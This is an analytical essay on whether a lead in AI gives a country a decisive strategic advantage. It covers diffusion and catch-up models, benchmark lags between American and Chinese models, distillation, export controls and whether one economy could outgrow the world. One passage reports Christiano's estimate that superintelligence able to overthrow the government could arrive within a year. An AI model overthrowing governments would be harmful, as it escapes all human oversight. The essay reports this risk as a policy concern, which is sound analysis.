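In a simplified case with constant speeds, the leader gains 1 unit of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 0.6, and diffusion closes 10 percent of the gap. If the gap is 1 unit, the follower gains 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 a month and falls further behind. If the gap is 10 units, it gains 1.6 and catches up a little. At 4 units it gains exactly 1, the same as the leader, and the gap stays there. In general the gap settles at

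*G* = (*v* − *a*) / *δ*

where *v* is the leader's speed and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. The leader was at the follower's present level *G*/*v* months ago, which here is a time lag of 4 months.

In this formula, the final gap does not depend on the size of the initial lead. Whether the leader starts 1 unit ahead or 20, the gap approaches 4 units, and its distance from 4 halves about every seven months. With constant speeds and some diffusion, the race is therefore not winner-take-all. A small lead can keep growing indefinitely only if diffusion stops or the leader's speed keeps rising relative to the follower's.

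| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | Gap closed each month | Capability gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.6 | 10% | 4 units | 4 months |
| Both double their speed | 2 | 1.2 | 10% | 8 units | 4 months |
| Diffusion halves | 1 | 0.6 | 5% | 8 units | 8 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 2 | 0.6 | 10% | 14 units | 7 months |
| Both speeds and diffusion double | 2 | 1.2 | 20% | 4 units | 2 months |

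If the leader's AI and its rival's both improve twice as fast, the gap in capability doubles while the lag stays at 4 months. A government that hears its rival is four months behind therefore knows little about how much better its own AI is unless it also knows how fast AI is improving.

If only the leader speeds up, both the gap and the lag grow, though the gap grows much more. A follower that closes 10 percent of the gap each month can't stay more than 10 months behind, however fast the leader moves, because at 10 months behind, a tenth of the gap equals one month of the leader's progress. Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen assumes a rival three years behind. In this model, a lag that long would require less than 3 percent of the gap to diffuse each month, even if the rival did no research of its own.

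AI might also speed up copying. A follower could use good AI engineers to reconstruct a published method or put a stolen model to work faster than human engineers could. If diffusion doubles along with both countries' speeds, the gap stays at 4 units and the lag halves. People who expect the gap to widen assume, usually without saying so, that research speeds up more than copying does.

An AI lead may grow because the leader can keep its best models to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see in its public models but becomes clear when the unreleased ones are included. Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't access. A follower may also lack the chips to use what it copies. It would then close a smaller fraction of the gap each month as the leader pulled ahead.

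### What happens when progress accelerates

Gan's full model replaces the constant speeds with research that gets faster as models improve and compute grows. Its scale runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to cross the scale, about 15 for the first half and 3 for the second.

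The follower starts six months behind, closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by diffusion, and gets 81 percent of its initial progress that way. Solving the equations with these values puts the follower only about 35 percent of the way along the scale when the leader reaches the end. By then the gap has grown from 6 percent of the scale to about 65 percent. The lag has shrunk from six months to about five, so someone who measured only the lag would think the follower was catching up.

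Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's position. Gan took the six-month lag and the 18-month crossing from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects fast progress. If the crossing were slower, the leader would advance less in six months, so the gap at each point would be smaller.

A leader that wants to use its lead to slow down for safety, as Aschenbrenner recommends, has to consider how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lag suggests, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In the constant-speed example, a follower 4 months behind needs about 5 months, and Gan's follower, 6 months behind, needs 12. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and made all its progress through its own research, it would need only 4.4 months. Leads of the same length can therefore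 allow pauses of very different lengths.

Gan also compares ways to widen this margin. Better security around algorithms, modeled as halving diffusion, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Restrictions on chips, modeled as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, lengthen it to 13.3 months. Neither turns a lead of months into one of years, though cutting off diffusion almost entirely would delay the follower more.

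### Whether slightly weaker AI is good enough

A wide gap matters only if the leader can do something decisive with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. They observe that supporters of racing seem to imagine a level of AI capability that gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level below. They think it more plausible that a country at level 30 would dominate one at level 15, while a country only slightly behind could still defend itself. Its defence against cyberattacks and its advice on strategy would be nearly as good as the leader's. It might also have more drones, and the political scientists Ding and Dafoe, whom they cite, argue that military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

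The reply is that in an intelligence explosion a few months could separate human-level AI from AI that is far beyond it. On Gan's scale, a follower three months behind would be only about halfway along when the leader reached the end. If both countries in the constant-speed example moved nearly four times as fast, a four-month lag would be a gap of 15 units, as large as the one between levels 15 and 30. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can accept this, because they argue that dominance needs a large gap and say it is an open question whether anyone will get one.

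Even if that reply is right, the leader has little time. If the follower is four months behind, its AI will be able to do in four months whatever the leader's can do today, so the leader has roughly that long to build its new weapons or disable its rivals' AI. When the explosion runs into diminishing returns, the leader's progress slows and the gap shrinks again as the follower keeps advancing. An explosion could therefore produce an enormous lead that lasts less than a year. That lead would become permanent only if the leader used it against its rivals in time, and they might anticipate this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that is about to lose to consider sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre.

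Much also depends on what the extra capability is good for. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security officials and experts and sets out the technical unknowns that would decide how much a lead matters. One is whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or abruptly as resources increase. If they arrive gradually, a state slightly behind is slightly worse off and has little reason to attack. If AI suddenly gives a decisive advantage beyond some threshold, even a small lead matters a great deal.

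A gradual improvement in an AI can have an abrupt effect. In one of Pruet and colleagues' examples, two sides plan military operations, and one sets a trap that looks attractive until the eighth move. An opponent that can reliably think nine moves ahead avoids it, but one that can think only seven ahead falls in. This small difference in planning ability decides the outcome only because of the trap's depth, and it would have no effect if the trap were four moves deep, since both opponents would avoid it.

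So far, frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. If that continues, the country that first crosses one important threshold will probably be the first to cross many. If AI instead becomes much stronger in some fields than in others, a country could have a decisive lead in cyberattacks, for example, and almost none in designing submarines.

The compute needed to reach a threshold determines how many states can follow the leader. If that is far more than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could reach it, and other countries might fall steadily behind in science. If little compute is needed, many states and even small groups could reach it, and the leader could not exclude them.

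Pruet and colleagues also ask whether a country with ten times an adversary's AI compute would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They do not answer this, but Gan's assumption about diminishing returns allows a rough estimate. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so a tenfold advantage makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The fivefold advantage that the United States had over China in AI clusters in May 2025 would make it about 2.2 times as fast. In the constant-speed model, if the follower's research adds 0.6 units a month and the leader's is 2.2 times as fast, the gap is about 7 units and the lag is between five and six months, which is a useful lead but far from one that grows without limit.

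A government may also be slow to redirect compute to a national purpose if it is spread across many companies, so the paper suggests measuring how long this would take in an emergency. A country with less compute but tighter control over it could be better placed in a short crisis.

### How fast people expect AI to improve

The speed of progress is therefore central, and informed people disagree widely about it. Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

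Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In about three years, AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award. Critics point out that AI is better at solving stated problems than at finding profound new questions. Patel answers that AI companies don't need such questions, because a training method that works is valuable even if nobody understands why. On this view, AI researchers largely search persistently and combine known ideas, which current AI does very well.

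The comparison with mathematics is persuasive about the kind of thinking involved, but less so about the speed. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model can take weeks and many chips. Some of the things that slow AI research therefore have no real counterpart in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the disagreement is mainly about a software-only feedback loop, in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use roughly fixed amounts of compute and real-world data. If this continued through many orders of magnitude, it could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. According to Patel's summary of the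 debate, Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate of about two. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But this assumes that each speed-up produces the next at the same rate, and one doubling at one company is weak evidence for that.

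On Erdil's slower path, a lead could still grow, but mostly through compute. A company with better models can earn more and buy more chips, which help it build still better models. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that about a third of the compute coming into use this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. This kind of growth takes years and outsiders can see it, so trailing states would have time to subsidise their own companies, pool their resources or form alliances.

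If AI advances quickly, other states would have very little time to respond, and the leader's position would depend on its security. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows development. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that the companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the system during the intelligence explosion and almost eliminate its lag when the gap in capability was widest.

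## How quickly trailing states can copy the leader

The second premise of the claim is that trailing states cannot copy the leader's AI in time. So far Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier by means less dramatic than stealing a finished superintelligence, many of them legal. The premise assumes that these means will stop working. Gan's model treats all copying as a single number, the share of the capability gap that closes each month. In practice copying happens through several channels, and the leader can block some of them much more easily than others.

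### What each channel carries

Rivals can copy any idea the leader publishes. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake Google. But papers usually leave out the training data and much of the engineering, and leading companies now publish little about how they train their best models.

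A rival can gain a great deal just from learning that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation at this stage would help, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how much. OpenAI said little about its methods, but *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which took the same approach.

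Suppose a leader has ten research directions that look equally promising, testing each one costs $100 million, and only one works. On average, the leader spends $550 million before it finds the right one. A follower that already knows which one works spends $100 million, though it still has to figure out the details itself.

Any state with enough chips can run and adapt an open-weight model. The release usually leaves out the training data and part of the method, so a country could use such models for years without learning to build one. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so open releases mostly spread abilities from China to other countries.

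People who change jobs take with them knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together. At present this mostly helps the leader. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, more compute and talented colleagues. Researchers who later return to China bring back what they learned, but not the compute they used.

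Stealing a model's weights gives a trailing state the most capability at once. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection could send them in about six hours. A thief who took a closed model of that size would have all its abilities without paying to train it, but the copy would not improve unless the thief could develop it further. Stolen research methods are less useful at first but may stay useful for longer, because they speed up the thief's own work.

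In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) says that frontier companies are not on course to secure themselves against a hostile state, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which intruders took a major AI company's data, and suspect that others may have gone unnoticed.

A follower learns much less from taking apart hardware. Examining a chip under a microscope reveals its layout, but not how to manufacture millions of copies with few defects. Arbel and Tokson, who think AI knowledge generally leaks fast, concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and unwritten manufacturing skills. Rivals can therefore copy some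 of an AI leader's advantages in months, but others may take them decades.

### Distillation and the effort to stop it

To distil a model, a company sends it many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This works best for abilities that are fully visible in the answers, such as writing code. It works less well if the stronger model's developer hides the model's reasoning, and it can't transfer abilities that no prompt brings out. The company also needs a good model of its own to start from.

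Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. Large models usually train on more than ten trillion tokens before they learn specialised skills. Distillation on this scale therefore can't replace the initial training, but it can cheaply supply examples of skilled work for the later stages.

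The count comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive wants tighter restrictions on China. Arbel and Tokson also report that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT and repeats jokes from OpenAI's GPT-4. That is weaker evidence, since V3 could have picked up both habits from ChatGPT output on the web.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers told The Information that the companies' latest models give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious and put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text, which could reveal that another model has trained on it (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*).

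In October, researchers at DeepSeek informally estimated that if these measures stopped distillation completely, the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, from three to six at the time. By this estimate, distillation saves Chinese companies three to six months, but they would still be less than a year behind without it. The measures may not stop distillation completely, because a company that loses its fake accounts can open new ones or pay others to collect the answers.

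### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lag by finding when the leader first reached the follower's best score on a set of tests, or benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own benchmarks to test DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. Other measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

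| Comparison | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, overall | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, overall | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
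| Open-weight behind closed models, visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber capabilities | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

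The difference between the last two rows suggests that public benchmarks make followers look better than they are. A company can tune its model to tests that anyone can read, or train on the questions by accident, but it can't easily do either with a private test. Companies also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI itself published.

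Release dates can also make a lag look shorter than it is. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months because Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Another put it at about six months, because Anthropic already had a stronger unreleased model, Mythos, in February, while Moonshot AI had probably released Kimi within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The same correction applies to R1, since OpenAI had built o1 some time before releasing it.

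At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones, and perhaps further behind American companies' unreleased models. These lags are much shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen. Even so, Epoch AI found in May that a four-month lag was roughly equal to the capability gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

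A model that is half a year old can still be powerful. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### Having a model and having the chips to run it

A country that copies a model can run many instances of it to do work, but each instance needs chips. If two countries have the same model and one has nine times as much compute, it can run about nine times as many instances. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would matter more. Chinese models did not quite catch up, but the difference in chips has become more important as AI does more of the work.

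Estimates of the American advantage over China in compute vary. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a ratio of five to one. Wang puts it at about seven to one in November 2026, Parrack at nine to one in October 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* at ten to one. The ratio is hard to estimate partly because Chinese companies rent many chips in other countries, and a count by location assigns those chips to the host country.

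In Parrack's example, the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times as much as China. The advantage in research is smaller. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also uses a square-root rule.

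The most detailed evidence on Chinese data centres comes from satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Three were already running, with an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

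Together these chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent. Comparing single sites doesn't show how the two countries' total capacities compare, since China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. But Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

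China has plenty of electricity but struggles to make enough good chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1 to 2 percent of American production.

One reason for the shortage is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which would give Nvidia about 100 times as much computing power in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

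Chinese chips have nevertheless started to run popular models and are beginning to power training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Training on them is harder than running a finished model, partly because their software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the food-delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips.

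### Export controls and the ways round them

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Chinese companies got round these controls by buying smuggled chips until the United States cracked down about a year ago, and then increasingly by renting chips in other countries, which was legal. Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power by renting, and Parekh reports that the rented chips played a vital part in training Kimi K3.

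China's renting of foreign computing grew very large. According to a *South China Morning Post* report summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), this remote access was equivalent to a million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and more than the combined performance of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, which equals about 690,000 H100s.

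A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of Horinger. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers places where chips are likely to be diverted, also need a licence for the chips themselves, unless they belong to American companies.

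The rule quickly affected Chinese companies. Moonshot AI dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, warned that the rule could affect its data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Nvidia stopped selling to China on 17 November, though the Chinese government had already been blocking imports to help domestic suppliers. One researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training.

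Some evasion of the chip controls will continue. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese parent companies, one of which changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. The high price shows that buyers can still get the chips but that the controls make them scarce.

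Over a longer period, the controls may help China become independent. According to experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), the new rule limits access now but adds to China's incentive to develop its own advanced chips. The shortage matters more than the incentive if the race ends within two or three years, because new chip factories take years to build, but the incentive could matter more if the race lasts into the 2030s.

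### Countries other than the United States and China

JPMorganChase calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race". By Segal's figures, all other countries together had about 10 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. An even split among twenty middle powers would give each about half a percent.

As users of AI, these countries are much closer to the frontier. They can rent American models or download Chinese ones, so they need be no further behind than the best open-weight model. They can also run smaller models on cheap equipment, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. The November rule does little to prevent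 this, because it covers computing for Chinese companies and not a French company's use of a model it has downloaded.

This access depends on other countries' decisions. Chinese companies could stop releasing weights, though users would keep the models they had already downloaded. A country that hosts a large data centre doesn't necessarily control it. Malaysia has the buildings and the electricity, but the United States can now decide whether new chips go there and whether they may serve Chinese customers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

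### Whether copying will become harder

The past few years may be a poor guide to how quickly rivals can copy the leader if AI takes over AI research. Today many people know valuable things about training frontier models, and any of them can change employers or talk to a friend. If AI systems made most of the discoveries, a small group could supervise them, and nobody else would need to know the details. The leader could also keep its best models in its own data centres and sell access only to weaker ones. Rivals would then be unable to distil the best models' outputs, download their weights, or learn from a public release which methods had worked, so copying would slow down while the leader's research sped up.

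The leading companies already publish less, make their models harder to distil, and use their strongest models internally before selling them. DeepSeek's researchers expect to fall further behind if distillation stops. Such barriers to copying are probably the best reason to doubt that followers will always stay within months of the frontier.

Commercial pressure works against secrecy. A company that is seven months ahead can keep a new model to itself for a few months, but after seven months its customers can get something equally good from a rival, perhaps more cheaply. The leading companies need those customers, because revenue pays for the chips and researchers that keep them ahead. But a government could pay a company to hold its models back, or the company might earn more by using them itself. A company with a larger lead could also wait longer before releasing a model, so secrecy might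 become easier as the lead grew.

Chip makers have a similar incentive to sell. FPRI's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing for years to keep selling to China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. A future American government that wanted the revenue or a trade deal could give up much of the advantage in compute with one decision.

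Automation would also make theft more rewarding. Knowledge now spread among thousands of people would be contained in the weights of one system, so a thief who copied the weights would gain the ability to do further research as well as the existing results. Fewer employees would mean fewer people for a spy to recruit, but the leader would still have to protect the weights on every machine that ran them. Parrack argues for slowing frontier research partly to gain time to protect the weights, much as Christiano does. The US government has formally dropped a category of export controls on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025, though these would have regulated legal transfers and not prevented theft.

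A state that stole the leader's best system would still be short of chips. If China stole the system and ran it on a ninth of the leader's compute, the square-root rule implies that its research would go about a third as fast. China would catch up on the day of the theft and then start to fall behind again. In the meantime, it would have the leader's best methods of attack and defence, which might be enough to resist a demand even though it could run far fewer copies of the system.

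## Whether one economy could outgrow all the others

A leader with the best AI and most of the chips could use both to grow its own economy. If that economy grew until the rest of the world's was small by comparison, the leader would gain, without attacking anyone, the overwhelming power that the third premise requires. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he holds his conclusions only tentatively.

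Davidson deliberately leaves out military force. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected to this. The American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can dominate neither country because both have nuclear weapons. Outgrowing the world might therefore not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, but it would still make most states less able to refuse the leader's demands.

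### Growth that speeds up

Rich economies have mostly grown exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times the size a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern once it automates physical as well as mental work. At present a country can use extra output to build more machines, but not to make more workers. With capable AI and robots it could do both, and the new workers would produce the output that paid for still more workers. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the equation behind Davidson's charts, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

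*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is initial output, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose two economies of sizes 3 and 1 neither trade nor copy each other, and *k* is 1/30 per year.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10% | 1 | 3.3% | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 4% | 5 |
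| 9 | 30 | 100% | 1.43 | 4.8% | 21 |

The smaller economy follows the same path 20 years behind, so the ratio grows while the time lag stays the same.

In the equation, the larger economy's first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so its output becomes infinite in year ten. A real economy would run short of energy or materials before then, and a robot factory needs some minimum time to build another. The equation can only describe the years before those limits begin to matter, though Davidson thinks the best possible technology might let an economy double its machines in weeks.

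The leader doesn't need growth that extreme. A note to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If both countries follow the same path until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

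### Trade and the need for half the world's output

Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy than like many separate ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries trade with each other, they are like the economy of size 3 in the example and the United States is like the economy of size 1, so the United States falls behind. Davidson concludes that a country must produce more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest.

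He thinks the leader in AI could outgrow all other economies, and cites Britain as the precedent. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output also grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States just over 70 percent of the total. China's ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds.

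Britain is a weak precedent for this, because its rise took four centuries and left it with far less than half of world output. The calculation also assumes that AI does not raise output in other countries. If their output tripled while America's rose eightfold, the ratio of American output to theirs would be 8:9, and the American share would be about 47 percent, just under half.

A trading bloc could outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a single country could, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. But the leader would then be a group of governments, and the United States would risk losing the majority of output it needed if it treated the other members as it treated outsiders.

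No country is self-sufficient, either. American chip production, for example, depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover how to make them if it stopped trading. Davidson accepts that the losses would be large but thinks a leading country might stop trading anyway. He imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

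This answer works only if everyone loses about equally, and the other countries might lose less because they could still trade among themselves. If the leader's output fell to a third of its earlier level and theirs fell to two thirds, the leader's share of the total would drop from 60 percent to 43 percent, and it would produce less than the others combined.

### Keeping the technology at home

Copying is the objection that Davidson finds most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technology. After AGI, trailing states could do the same with new robots and factories.

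The leader's own companies would help other countries catch up. When an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one, both profit, but other German companies can then study the robot and learn to build something similar without paying the American company. The sale makes the United States richer but reduces its future share of the world economy. For the United States to outgrow everyone else, its government would have to forbid many profitable sales, and its citizens would have to accept being poorer for a while in order to hold other countries back even more.

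Davidson doubts that the United States would try to outgrow other democracies under anything like its present government. A small group that had seized power might, especially if obedient AI ran the government and the economy for it. He thinks the United States and its allies would more likely try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending existing controls on AI chips.

The speed of copying is also in dispute. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that reverse engineering still happens at human speed. If the leader's economy were moving 100 times as fast as today's, engineers who spent a year copying a robot would finish with a design that was out of date by a century of progress at today's pace. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because someone copying a product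 starts with more clues than its inventor had.

The commenter answered that AI six months behind the leader's could be hopelessly weak in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Davidson partly agreed that Germany might well be too slow to catch up using Chinese AI. But he expects the software explosion to end eventually, after which trailing states would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. They could then catch up if the industrial build-up still had years to go. The commenter thought the build-up would be so fast that the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy by then. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, so neither of them has much evidence about how long the build-up would take.

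A bloc that could shut others out might still hesitate to set the precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them cut off the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later cut off the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts. Davidson answers that a national government can stop part of its economy from breaking away, and that a common ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together. AI might also help the members make binding promises, or they might take the risk. Ideology looks like weak protection, given the recent American tariff ultimatum to Canada, a fellow democracy.

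After weighing these objections, Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it makes a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country will do that.

### Who would keep the gains

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI is more valuable when it has factories and workers to direct. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad, even if the United States is far ahead in AI. In his example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, where the government can tax what they produce.

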